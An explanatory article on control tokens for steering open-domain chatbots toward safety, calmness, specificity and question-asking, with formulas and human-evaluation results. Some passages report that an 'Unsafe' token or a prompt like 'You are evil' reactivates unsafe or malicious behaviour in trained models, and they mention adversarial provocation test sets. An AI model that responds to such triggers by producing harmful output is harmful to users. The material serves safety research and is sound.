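# Control tokens for safety, style and specificity in open-domain chatbots

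## What is a control token, and which chatbots was it built for?

A control token is a label that developers add to the input of a text-generating model to name a property, or attribute, that the output should have, such as "calm" or "safe". Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers, many of them at Facebook AI Research, used these labels to steer open-domain dialogue models, which are chatbots trained to converse on any subject. Each training example carries a label that describes its reply, so the model learns to link the label with the attribute. This is called conditional training. When the chatbot is in use, the developer fixes the label to the desired value.

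*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) prints one conversation with the replies a chatbot gave under different control tokens. The user has been talking about how good-looking football players are, and then asks how the chatbot feels about "the lesser competent folk". Under the token "calm", the chatbot calls this a good question and says it has no real opinion and just enjoys watching the game. Under "hostile", it swears at the user and ends, "If you don't like it, don't watch it. Simple as that." The token changed the manner of the reply, but neither reply really takes up the question, and both drift back to football.

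Xu and colleagues fed the label into the network by appending it to the end of the conversation, as if it were one more word. Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues did the same with 217 styles in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (2020). In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues instead fed the label in as a short list of learned numbers at every step of writing the reply. With either method, a single trained network covers all the settings and can switch between them without retraining.

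### How the chatbots were made

When Meta AI (then Facebook AI) announced its chatbot BlenderBot, it observed that conversational software had so far done best at fixed tasks such as booking a flight. An open-domain model has no task to complete, so developers could not define a correct reply in advance and trained it to imitate people.

The usual machinery was a sequence-to-sequence network. One part, the encoder, turns the conversation so far into numbers. The other, the decoder, produces a reply one token at a time, where "token" has its wider meaning of a word or a fragment of a word. If x is the conversation so far and y is a reply of T tokens, the network gives that reply the probability

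P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Training adjusts the network to make the replies people gave more probable. A control token is an extra input that the network conditions on, along with x.

See and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM, a small network of an older kind, and pretrained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and responses. Most later experiments started from BlenderBot, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) presented in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. BlenderBot uses the Transformer, the architecture that also underlies today's large language models, and has versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

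In pretraining, the two larger networks learned to produce a Reddit comment given the thread above it, using 1.5 billion comments posted up to July 2019. Nine data-cleaning rules removed comments by known bots, comments with web links, comments under five characters and so on, but none screened for offensive language.

Reddit threads are group discussions and a chatbot has one partner, so Roller and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks, meaning that they trained them further on a smaller and cleaner collection. It consisted of four sets of conversations between paid crowdworkers:

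- ConvAI2 (140,000 utterances) has pairs of strangers getting to know each other, each playing a character sketched in a few sentences, called a persona. It is the competition version of PersonaChat, the dataset on which See and colleagues fine-tuned their model.
- Empathetic Dialogues (50,000 utterances) pairs a worker who describes an emotional situation with a worker who listens and responds.
- Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000 utterances) has workers discuss one of 1,250 topics, from e-books to toga parties, with relevant Wikipedia text supplied.
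- Blended Skill Talk, or BST (76,000 utterances), mixes the other three. One worker in each pair could pick from replies suggested by bots that had each learned one of the three skills.

This process produced the 2.7-billion-parameter model BST 2.7B, which Xu and colleagues used as their base model. Smith and colleagues started from the same network after it was trained on Reddit but before it was fine-tuned. Some experiments used smaller models to save computing. The calm and hostile replies above, for example, come from 400-million-parameter networks.

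### What imitation brought with it

A network trained to imitate many people's conversations tends to give generic replies, because replies that fit almost any conversation get the most probability. BlenderBot favored these replies because it used beam search, which extends several partial replies in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. When See and colleagues' baseline model was told that its partner was studying law, it answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" In 100 conversations with crowdworkers, BST 2.7B used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, compared with six times by people in the same number of utterances.

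Chatbots are also inconsistent, for a related reason. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained on the writing of millions of people with different opinions and tones behaves more like a chameleon than like one person. Roller and colleagues saw this in BlenderBot's logs. When a user mentioned having a dog, the chatbot tended to say that it had one too and loved walking it. It also occasionally contradicted itself.

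These chatbots can also be offensive. Roller and colleagues tested the 90-million-parameter version with a safety classifier, a separate model that judges whether an utterance is offensive. When the model had only been pretrained on Reddit, the classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit threads, close to the 18.5% for human replies. The model's Reddit habits carried over to the much politer ConvAI2 conversations, where 12.1% of its replies were flagged, against 3.8% of the crowdworkers'. Fine-tuning on the four crowdsourced datasets cut the rate to 1.6% on ConvAI2, but it was still 9.5% on Reddit threads. Roller and colleagues thought that removing offensive examples from the training data would not solve the problem either, because these models tend to copy their input, including a user's insults.

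Control tokens address all of this from one angle. The training data contains calm replies and hostile ones, dull replies and specific ones. Writing z for the label, an unlabelled model has in effect learned a blend:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Each term represents one kind of reply, weighted by how often people give that kind in that conversation. Fixing z keeps one term and drops the weights. The developer can therefore train on all the data and still choose which kind of reply the model gives, as long as the labels are accurate and the model has learned what they mean.

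### Where the idea came from

Chatbot researchers borrowed the method from machine translation. English has one word for "you", but German has a familiar form and a polite one, so an English sentence often doesn't show which form the translation should use. In *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) used grammatical rules to label the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles as polite, informal or neutral. They then added a marker for politeness or informality to the end of the English sentence. At test time, the user picks the marker. "Give me the telephone!" becomes "Geben Sie mir das Telefon!" with the polite marker and "Gib mir das Telefon!" with the informal one.

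On 2,000 sentences containing "you", 96% of translations under the polite marker came out polite or neutral, and 98% of those under the informal marker came out informal or neutral. Two details matter for later chatbots. Sennrich and colleagues left the marker off half of the labelled examples so that the system would still translate properly without one. The marker was also only a soft constraint. "You foolish boy" stayed informal even under the polite marker because its wording was so strongly informal.

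In *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016) controlled the length of summaries by giving the network the desired length as a number. One variant gave the decoder a learned numerical representation of the remaining length before every word. Another used the desired length to set the decoder's initial memory. For a story about the skater Michelle Kwan, the second variant produced "kwan quits us figure skating" with a 30-byte limit, and a fuller headline that mentioned the championships and the Olympics with a 75-byte limit.

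Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, turned this into an actual token. They sorted summaries into length ranges, gave each range its own marker, and placed the marker in front of the article. Other markers named a person or place the summary should mention, or the news outlet whose style it should follow. The correct length marker raised the overlap between the model's summaries and human ones from 37.7 to 39.2 on a standard score (ROUGE-1), but the correct outlet marker did not change the score. Unlike house style, length is easy to define and count, so this result was an early hint that some attributes would be harder to control than others.

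*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) brought the method to general text generation. Its model, also called CTRL, was a Salesforce language model with 1.63 billion parameters. It was trained on 140 gigabytes of text in which every passage began with a "control code" for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular section of Reddit. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider when the code was for horror fiction, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 when the code was for reviews. Web addresses also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues gave the model three invented addresses for a news story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year, and it wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018.

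CTRL's labels took almost no work to produce, because text from the web comes with its source. Most of the attributes that chatbot developers cared about, such as calmness and safety, had no ready-made label, so a person or a program had to judge each reply first. That makes their labels closer to Sennrich's grammatical rules than to CTRL's codes.

### How researchers measured the results

Two automatic scores recur in this literature, and both compare the model with what a person said in the same conversation. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the human reply:

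perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Scores are comparable only between models that divide text into the same set of tokens, so, for example, the scores of BlenderBot's 90-million-parameter version cannot be compared with those of its larger versions.

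F1 measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the human reply. *TransferTransfo* (2019), which describes an entry to the ConvAI2 competition, defines it over content words. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the human reply, and R is the share of the human's words that also occur in the model's reply. Suppose the person said "I teach music in Boston" and the model said "I love music". One of the model's two content words matches, and one of the human's three, so F1 is 0.4. The measure's weakness is that an equally sensible reply about painting would score zero. See and colleagues note that word-overlap scores have little or no correlation with human judgments of dialogue.

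See and colleagues' baseline had a perplexity of 26.83 and an F1 of 17.02 (out of 100) on their validation data. On the competition's hidden test set, the best perplexity was 16.28 and the best F1 was 19.5, according to *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019).

People judge chatbots in two ways. In the first, a person chats with the bot and then rates it on a numerical scale. See and colleagues describe the competition's question, "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", with answers from 1 to 4. Some raters score more generously than others. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) introduced a method that avoids this problem by asking for a comparison. A judge sees two complete conversations, each with a different chatbot, and picks one. The question for engagingness is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and for humanness it is "Which speaker sounds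 more human?" Because the judges work from saved conversations, researchers can compare a new model with one they have no access to.

Roller and colleagues compared BST 2.7B with Meena, a Google chatbot, using the conversations Google had published, which left out some toxic ones. Judges preferred BST 2.7B to Meena by 75% to 25% on engagingness and by 65% to 35% on humanness. When they compared BST 2.7B's conversations with conversations between two people, 49% favored BST 2.7B on engagingness and 51% favored the people.

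The chats behind these numbers began with "Hi!" and could be as short as 14 turns, too short for a judge to tire of a chatbot's pet phrases, and Roller and colleagues did not believe that they were anywhere near human conversation. The settings used to generate replies also affected the results. BlenderBot's decoder had to produce at least 20 tokens per reply; without that minimum, the same BST 2.7B only tied with Meena on engagingness, 50 to 50. Perplexity would not have shown this difference, since it does not depend on how the reply is chosen. And although the 9.4-billion-parameter BlenderBot had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion one, judges preferred the smaller model by 56% to 44%.

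Small differences in such comparisons are mostly noise. In one of Roller and colleagues' tests, with about 140 judgments, a 57 to 43 split was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues wanted models that were safer than BST 2.7B and just as engaging, so a tie on engagingness was a good result for them. But a test of that size can also show a tie when the control token has made the chatbot slightly less engaging.

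## How is a chatbot trained to follow a control token?

Conditional training starts from ordinary conversations in which a person has already replied. The developer labels each reply, attaches the label as a token and trains the network on the labelled conversations. When the chatbot is in use, there is no human reply to label, so the developer has to choose a fixed token.

### Labelling the replies

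BlenderBot's pretraining data was far too large for people to label, so researchers used imputed labels, which come from a rule or a classifier.

Some rules are very simple. See and colleagues counted a reply as asking a question if it contained a question mark. For specificity, they scored how rare the reply's words were. If a dataset has R replies and c_w of them contain the word w, the word's inverse document frequency is

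IDF(w) = log(R / c_w)

See and colleagues rescaled this so that the most common word in the vocabulary scored 0 and the rarest scored 1, then averaged the scores of the words in each reply. The average can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a control token has to come from a fixed set, so they sorted the replies into ten equal-sized buckets and used each reply's bucket as its token.

Questions needed a different scheme, because a good conversation partner asks some questions but not in every reply. The token had eleven values, from 0 to 10, and a value of 7 meant that 70% of replies should contain a question. See and colleagues randomly assigned training examples to these values, in proportions that gave each value the right share of questions. The developer sets the rate of questions for the whole conversation, and the network determines which replies contain them. See and colleagues found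 that the network generally did this well.

Word lists work for attributes that show up in particular words. *Queens are Powerful too* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2019) used lists of gendered words to sort replies from LIGHT, a text-based fantasy adventure game, into four bins. In the test set, 61% of replies had no gendered words, 27% had only male ones, 8% had only female ones and 5% had both. The lists left out "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT, so a reply containing either word could be wrongly labelled gender-neutral.

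No word list captures calmness or safety, so researchers trained a classifier for these attributes on labeled examples. Smith and colleagues took their 217 styles from Image-Chat, a dataset in which crowdworkers discussed a picture, each writing in an assigned style. A chatbot trained directly on Image-Chat sometimes talked about pictures that weren't there, so they used Image-Chat only to train a style classifier. They then used the classifier to label BlenderBot's four fine-tuning datasets and trained the chatbot on those.

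The classifier named the right style for only 13.0% of replies in Image-Chat's own test set, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. That probably understates its usefulness, since the styles include near-synonyms such as "sympathetic", "empathetic", "compassionate" and "caring". Its most common label was "knowledgeable" for Wizard of Wikipedia, where workers had encyclopedia text in front of them, and "sympathetic" for the listeners in Empathetic Dialogues.

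Xu and colleagues used the same method for safety. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and other messages that people had marked as offensive or inoffensive, then used it to label each reply in the chatbot's training data "Safe" or "Unsafe".

### Attaching the token and training

A developer can put the control token at the end of the conversation, feed it to the decoder at every step, or use it as the decoder's start symbol, the input from which it produces the first word of a reply. See and colleagues got the best results by feeding it in at every step, representing each value as a list of ten numbers. To control two attributes at once, a developer can join two such lists.

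This method probably works better because the decoder never has to store the token or find it among the words of the conversation. Later Transformer chatbots still took the token at the end of the conversation. That placement requires no change to the network, and a Transformer's decoder can access any part of the input whenever it produces a word. See and colleagues' ranking comes from a small LSTM and may not hold for Transformers.

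Training then minimizes

loss = −(1/T) × Σ_t log P(y_t | x, z, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The training loss is the usual one for a chatbot, with the control token z added to the input. At each position, the network receives the conversation, the token and the human's words up to that point, and the loss is low if the network gives the next word a high probability. See and colleagues started from their trained baseline, set the new parameters to small random values, and continued training until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving.

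The network learns to use z only because z helps it predict the next word. This formula does not check whether the network follows the token. The label comes from the reply itself, so it gives information about the words to come. If the token means "question", for example, "what" and "do" are more likely first words.

A control token usually makes a reply only slightly easier to predict. A label with two equally common values can lower the summed loss for a whole reply by at most log 2, or about 0.69, on average. For a reply of 20 tokens, that is 0.035 per token, which would lower a perplexity of 10 to about 9.7. A label chosen from 217 styles can carry more information. On Blended Skill Talk, Smith and colleagues' chatbot had a perplexity of 9.93 when trained without labels, and 9.39 when trained with them and given the classifier's label for each human reply. A token that changes the tone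 of every reply may therefore barely reduce the training loss.

The loss also has no term that penalizes bad replies. Training makes each reply more likely under its own token, so an unsafe reply becomes less likely under "Safe" only because other replies become more likely. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) notes that this kind of training makes it hard to penalize particular outputs, even with control tokens.

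### What a perfectly trained token does

With unlimited data and perfect training, the network would reach the distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

P(y | x, z) = P(y | x) × P(z | x, y) / P(z | x)

The first factor, P(y | x), is how often people give the reply y in the conversation x. P(z | x, y) is how often the labeller labels that reply z. P(z | x) is how often z occurs across all replies to x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of the replies add up to one.

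Suppose people respond to "I'm studying law" with "That sounds fun" 60% of the time, "What kind of law?" 30% of the time and "Do you enjoy it?" 10% of the time. Under a token that means "question", the first reply drops to zero and the other two rise to 75% and 25%, so "What kind of law?" is still three times as likely as "Do you enjoy it?"

The token changes how likely the model is to generate each of the replies it could already generate, but it doesn't add new ones. For example, a "question" token won't lead the model to generate a thoughtful question about law if it would never generate one otherwise.

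Reweighting can still change a chatbot a lot. If one reply in 200 has a certain style, setting the token to that style can make such replies 200 times as common. A real network also generalizes, so it may apply a style it learned from conversations about cooking to a conversation about football, and write a sentence that isn't in the training data.

The same formula appears in reinforcement learning, where machines learn from rewards. One method labels recordings of past behavior with the total reward each one earned, trains a network to imitate the actions given the label, and then gives it a high-reward label. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that the resulting network reweights the recorded behavior by this formula. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*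 (2025) concludes from this that the network can do no better than the best recording in the dataset.

A developer can also control a chatbot by using the right-hand side of the formula, with an ordinary model for P(y | x) and a separate classifier that supplies the other factor while the model writes. *FUDGE* (2021) does this with a classifier that estimates, for each possible next word, whether the finished text will have the attribute. Conditional training teaches the model the left-hand side directly, so the chatbot needs no second model once it is in use.

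### When the labels are wrong

In the formula, z is the label and not the attribute itself. A perfectly trained chatbot therefore reproduces the labeller's mistakes. Let u be the share of replies that are unsafe, r the share of unsafe replies that the labeller catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Under the "Safe" token, the share of replies that are unsafe is

u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

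Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 160 out of 1,000 replies are unsafe. The labeller catches 80% of these and labels the other 32 "Safe". It wrongly flags 5% of the 840 safe replies and labels the other 798 "Safe". In total, 830 replies are labelled "Safe", and 32 of them, or 3.9%, are unsafe.

Now suppose the conversations are more hostile, so that 450 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the labeller catches only half of them while still flagging 5% of the safe ones. That leaves 225 unsafe replies and about 523 safe ones under the "Safe" label, so 30% of the chatbot's replies would be unsafe even if it learned the token perfectly.

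False alarms matter much less than misses. If the labeller in the first case flagged 20% of the safe replies instead of 5%, the unsafe share would rise only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

Both changes in the second case are realistic. People tend to answer insults with insults, and classifiers do worse on conversations designed to be difficult. One of Xu and colleagues' safety classifiers scored 85.0 on Wikipedia comments but only 61.0 on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) test set, which consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. (The score, out of 100, combines the share of unsafe messages that the classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.)

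Researchers have studied noisy labels more closely in image generators. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a generator trained in the standard way on noisy labels learns the corrupted categories, so it sometimes produces the wrong kind of image. Image quality also fell. But *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes a newer type of generator whose images stayed good while their match with the requested label collapsed. If chatbots behave like the newer type, a developer might not notice the problem from reading the replies, because they would still be fluent.

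Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which gives the token a slightly different meaning from its name. In an example from *GeDi* (2020), a model that learns positive and negative tokens from movie reviews tends to predict movie-review words such as "cinematic", whatever the topic. Smith and colleagues' chatbot had a similar problem with the token "knowledgeable". When a user mentioned listening to Bach, it replied that Bach "was born in Bavaria, Germany", but he was born in Eisenach, in Thuringia. The classifier had judged whether replies sounded knowledgeable, so the chatbot learned to sound knowledgeable under that token.

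### When the network doesn't learn the token

Even with accurate labels, a network can fail to learn a token if one of the token's values has too few examples. Training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so if a value covers a share α of them, the network's error under that value can be up to 1/α times the average error. The rarest of Dinan and colleagues' bins holds 4.6% of replies, so the error there can be up to about 22 times the average. For their setting, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the trained network and the ideal one, and that limit also grows in proportion to 1/α.

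To teach a control token that avoids a fault, the developer needs plenty of training examples of the fault. See and colleagues found this when they tried to stop their chatbot from repeating itself so often. They labelled each training reply by how much it overlapped with the speaker's earlier messages, but too few of the replies were repetitive for the network to learn the control.

A token also has little effect if its value is already predictable from the conversation. In Bayes' rule, P(z | x) is then close to one, and so is P(z | x, y) for nearly every likely reply, so dividing by the first and multiplying by the second changes almost nothing. For example, almost every reply in a polite conversation would be safe, so the label "safe" gives the network little help in predicting the next word, and training does little to make the network use it.

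Smith and colleagues' styles do much better on this count. They trained a classifier to guess a reply's style from the previous message alone, and it was right only 2.1% of the time, so most of the information in the label can't be inferred from that message. When they gave the chatbot these guesses instead of labels taken from the reply, its perplexity rose to 11.30, worse than the 10.29 it had with no label.

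A network can also come to depend on its labels. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on strings generated from 32 artificial grammars. For some networks, half of the training strings carried labels identifying the grammar. The labels improved prediction only when the network also had them at test time. Without them, the network trained on the fullest labels never completed a string grammatically from its first five symbols, while a network trained without labels did so 81% of the time. Given 25 symbols, the two were about equal. The network trained with labels seems not to have learned to recognize a grammar from a few symbols, because the label already identified it. This is a reason to be careful about training a chatbot with a control token and then running it without one.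 Smith and colleagues also left the label off some of their training examples.

Attributes that depend on how a reply relates to the conversation are the hardest to learn. See and colleagues tried to control whether a reply was related to the partner's last message. They represented the meaning of each message as a list of numbers, measured how similar the two lists were, sorted the similarity scores into buckets, and used the bucket as the token. The network learned only a very weak connection between this token and its replies, although it had learned to control question-asking and blandness.

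The difference is probably that a "question" token favors much the same words in every conversation, while a "related" token favors words about grandfathers in one and words about coffee in the next. To follow the "related" token, the network has to learn a comparison instead of a fixed preference.

Safety is partly this kind of attribute. In one of Xu and colleagues' test conversations, a user says they go to the park to see if they can take people's things when nobody is looking. BST 2.7B answers, "That sounds like a lot of fun", and asks about pets. The reply is harmless on its own, so a labeller given only the reply would label it safe.

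### Keeping the unsafe examples or discarding them

A developer with a safety classifier could skip the control tokens and delete the training examples the classifier flags as unsafe. Ideally, the results would be identical, because a chatbot given a "Safe" token imitates the same replies as a chatbot trained only on "Safe" examples. In practice, there are reasons to prefer each method.

Deleting examples wastes data. When Xu and colleagues removed every example in which the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it, 70% of the pretraining data was left. Removing everything by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged left only 30%. With control tokens, the network can still learn grammar, facts and the usual course of a conversation from the unsafe examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the same comparison for reinforcement learning, but they note that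 a network may need to be larger if it has to learn how to behave under every label.

A chatbot may also still copy a user's insults after deletion. But the two approaches performed about equally in Xu and colleagues' automatic test on Reddit threads. The classifier flagged 6.1% of replies with the "Safe" token, 5.8% after deletion, and about 16% with neither.

Keeping unsafe examples in the training data also teaches the chatbot to give unsafe replies on request. When Xu and colleagues set the token to "Unsafe", the classifier flagged 74% of the replies. Anyone who can change the token can make the chatbot reply this way, including anyone who downloads a published model.

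More recent work suggests that hiding the label may not be enough. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes language models trained on insecure code, a kind of training that can make a model malicious in general. The training prompts included an instruction describing the models as malicious and evil, which worked much like an "Unsafe" token. Without this instruction, the trained models rarely misbehaved. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the malice back, and to some degree so did "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) mentions a similar weakness in a "quarantine token" from O'Brien and colleagues, which nearby cues in the text can reactivate. If the examples are deleted instead of labelled, the model does not learn a setting from them that a prompt could trigger.

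## Did controlling specificity and question-asking improve conversations?

See and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with 28 versions of their chatbot. People most enjoyed a version with a control token for question-asking, which they rated almost as highly as a human partner. But most of its lead over the plain chatbot came from a separate change that stopped it from repeating itself and didn't use a token. The specificity token made conversations slightly more interesting but had no clear effect on how much people enjoyed them.

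### Measuring specificity

The specificity labels come from the inverse document frequency (IDF) of a reply's words, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled score is called normalized inverse document frequency, or NIDF:

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − min_idf) / (max_idf − min_idf)

The lowest and highest IDFs in the vocabulary are min_idf and max_idf.

Suppose the dataset has a million replies. The most common word, "I", occurs in 500,000 of them and has an NIDF of 0, while the rarest words occur in 10. If "love" occurs in 50,000 replies and "music" in 10,000, their NIDFs are 0.21 and 0.36, and "I love music" scores the average of the three, 0.19. If "bluegrass" occurs in 100 replies, its NIDF is 0.79, so replacing "music" with "bluegrass" raises the score to 0.33.

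The real word counts came partly from the Twitter messages used in pretraining, according to the project's code page, ParlAI's *Controllable Dialogue*. On the resulting scale, people's replies in PersonaChat averaged 0.212 and the baseline chatbot's averaged 0.166. Swapping one ordinary word for a fairly rare one in a ten-word reply would make about that much difference.

NIDF measures how rare a word is, regardless of whether it fits the sentence. This does little harm when developers use NIDF to label training replies, because people wrote those replies and their rare words usually make sense. It matters more when a developer uses NIDF to choose the words of a new reply.

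See and colleagues numbered the ten specificity buckets from 0 to 9 and used one bucket for a whole conversation. Similarly, they set the question token to one of eleven rates for a whole conversation, so they didn't have to build a separate process to decide whether each reply should ask a question.

### Weighted decoding

See and colleagues compared control tokens with weighted decoding, which leaves training alone and changes how the chatbot picks its words. Beam search builds a reply by scoring each possible next word w. Weighted decoding adds a term to that score:

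score(y₁ … y_{t−1}, w) = score(y₁ … y_{t−1}) + log P(w | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) + Σ_i λ_i f_i(w)

The first two terms, the score of the reply so far and the log of the probability that the network gives to w, are ordinary beam search. In the last term, f_i(w) is a feature of the word, such as its NIDF, and λ_i is a weight that the developer chooses. A positive weight favors words with the feature, and a negative weight discourages them. The developer can use several features at once and combine them with a control token.

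Because the scores are logarithms, adding to a word's score has the same effect as multiplying its probability. In the example above, "bluegrass" has an NIDF 0.43 higher than "music". With a weight of 4, its score rises by 1.7 more than the score of "music", which multiplies its probability relative to "music" by about 5.5. With a weight of 10, the factor is about 70, enough to put "bluegrass" into many sentences where it makes no sense.

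Features can also depend on the conversation. To reduce repetition, See and colleagues gave a weight of −3.5 to a feature that equals 1 if adding the word would repeat a two-word sequence from one of the chatbot's earlier messages, and 0 otherwise. They also banned content words that the chatbot had already used by giving them a weight of minus infinity.

Weighted decoding needs no retraining or examples of the attribute, but it slows the chatbot down and needs an attribute that it can measure one word at a time. Question-asking doesn't fit that requirement well. With a feature that marked question words, a negative weight could suppress statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a positive weight could produce "Who? When? How?" The human study therefore controlled question-asking only with the token.

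### How much control each method gave

On its own, the question token worked almost perfectly. The share of replies containing a question rose from 1.40% at setting 0 to 97.72% at setting 10. When See and colleagues added repetition control, the share at setting 10 was only 79.67%. Many questions contain "do you" or "what is", and the penalty on repeated two-word sequences made it hard for the chatbot to reuse these phrases.

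They fixed this by running beam search without that penalty, then applying it only to choose among the finished candidates. This raised the question rate to 99.54%, but it also increased the share of the chatbot's two-word sequences that repeated its earlier messages from 1.27% to 7.64%. The share for people was 4.65%.

The specificity token had a smaller effect. Average NIDF rose from 0.148 at the lowest setting to 0.246 at the highest. When a user said "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment", the chatbot answered "Sounds like you are a great person!" at setting 0 and "That sounds like a rewarding career!" at setting 8. Neither reply is very specific, but both make sense.

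Weighted decoding had a much wider range, with averages from 0.111 to 0.404 in the versions that crowdworkers tested. With a weight of 3, the chatbot added a sensible question about how long the user had been studying. With a weight of 7, it replied, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test." With a weight of 10, it produced what looks like fragments of several languages. The weight at which replies stopped making sense varied between conversations, so no single weight gave strong control without risking nonsense.

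Raising the specificity token from 0 to 9 also had the side effect of reducing the share of See and colleagues' chatbot replies that contained a question, from 48.75% to 8.50%. Questions in small talk consist largely of common words, so the most specific training replies probably included few questions, and the network learned both patterns together. With weighted decoding at a weight of 4, replies were about as specific as people's, and 45.53% of the chatbot's replies still contained a question.

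Tokens failed to control the other two attributes, repetition and relatedness to the partner's last message, as explained earlier. The baseline repeated itself far more than anything in the training data, and 46.85% of its two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier messages, ten times the rate for people.

Weighted decoding could control both. For relatedness, the feature was how similar in meaning each candidate word was to the user's last message. The baseline's response to "Do you go get coffee often" was "I do, when I am not playing the piano." With a weight of 5, the response was "I do, usually at starbucks." With a weight of 11, it was a list of drinks.

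### What crowdworkers thought

In the human study, a crowdworker chatted with one version of the chatbot for six turns and then rated it on eight qualities, including engagingness, interestingness, listening and humanness. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each version. See and colleagues adjusted the scores for differences in raters' generosity. On the four-point engagingness scale, human partners scored 3.04.

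These are the results for the question token, with repetition control switched on throughout:

| Question setting | Replies with a question | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.84 |
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.88 |
| 4 | 48.9% | 2.88 |
| 7 | 65.7% | 2.99 |
| 10 | 79.7% | 2.87 |
| 10, with the changed decoder | 99.5% | 2.74 |

Engagingness peaked when 65.7% of replies contained a question, more than twice the 28.8% in human conversations. But each score has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so 65.7% may be no better than 50% or 80%. The scores do suggest that a question in every reply is too many, though only 11.9% of the crowdworkers who chatted with the 99.5% version said that it asked too much. The version with questions in 48.9% of its replies got the best listening score.

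The specificity token shows no such pattern. Its engagingness scores at settings 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9 were 2.93, 2.74, 2.80, 2.91 and 2.78. The blandest version did as well as any, which suggests that this token did not make the chatbot more enjoyable. With weighted decoding, engagingness rose to 2.96 at a weight of 4 but fell to 2.39 at a weight of 8, where many replies were nonsense.

Controlling relatedness did not improve conversations. Before the study, See and colleagues read 100 replies and judged that a relatedness weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. But crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener than the one without the control. The controlled version used rarer words and made less sense. The researchers suspected that crowdworkers minded odd replies more than the researchers did, and minded bland or unrelated ones less.

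### What the tokens added to repetition control

Every version with a token also had repetition control, so comparing it with the plain chatbot measures the combined effect of both. The table below separates the two effects. Each controlled version after the second row adds one change to the repetition-controlled chatbot.

| Version | Average NIDF | Replies with a question | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
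| Beam search, no control | 0.166 | 80.9% | 2.29 |
| Repetition control | 0.177 | 50.0% | 2.82 |
| Stricter repetition control | 0.179 | 44.6% | 2.97 |
| Question token, setting 7 | 0.177 | 65.7% | 2.99 |
| Specificity token, setting 7 | 0.216 | 16.5% | 2.91 |
| Specificity by weighted decoding, weight 4 | 0.212 | 45.5% | 2.96 |
| People | 0.212 | 28.8% | 3.04 |

The best chatbot scored 0.70 points higher than the plain one. Repetition control accounts for 0.53 of those points, or about three quarters, and the question token added the other 0.17. If the errors in the scores with and without the token are independent, 0.17 is only about one standard deviation of the difference between those scores, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the token helped.

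The token's contribution looks even smaller next to the stricter repetition control, which also stopped the chatbot from repeating two-word sequences within a message or copying them from its partner. See and colleagues had added these rules for the relatedness experiments, to stop the chatbot from parroting the user, and discovered only later that the rules helped by themselves. Without a token, this version scored 2.97, almost the same as the version with the question token. It also had the highest humanness score of any version, 2.62, compared with 3.35 for people. Nobody tested the question token with the stricter rules, so it is unknown whether adding it would have helped further.

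Repetition control, which blocked repeated phrases, also reduced the share of replies containing a question, from 80.9% for the plain chatbot to 50.0%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking fewer questions, or at least from not repeating the same ones.

Much of this improvement came from fixing a fault in the decoder. In a later blog post, lead author See noted that beam search had turned out to be a key cause of repetitive and generic text, and that methods that pick words partly at random may suit chatbots better. She had not tested whether the controls would work as reliably with those methods.

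### Were the more specific chatbots more interesting?

Interestingness ratings barely changed with specificity, which surprised See and colleagues. They wondered if crowdworkers had rated the task of chatting in character rather than the chatbot. So they showed new judges pairs of saved conversations, one from a more specific version of the chatbot and one from the repetition-controlled baseline, and asked which chatbot was more interesting. After removing careless judges, they had about 300 judgments for each comparison.

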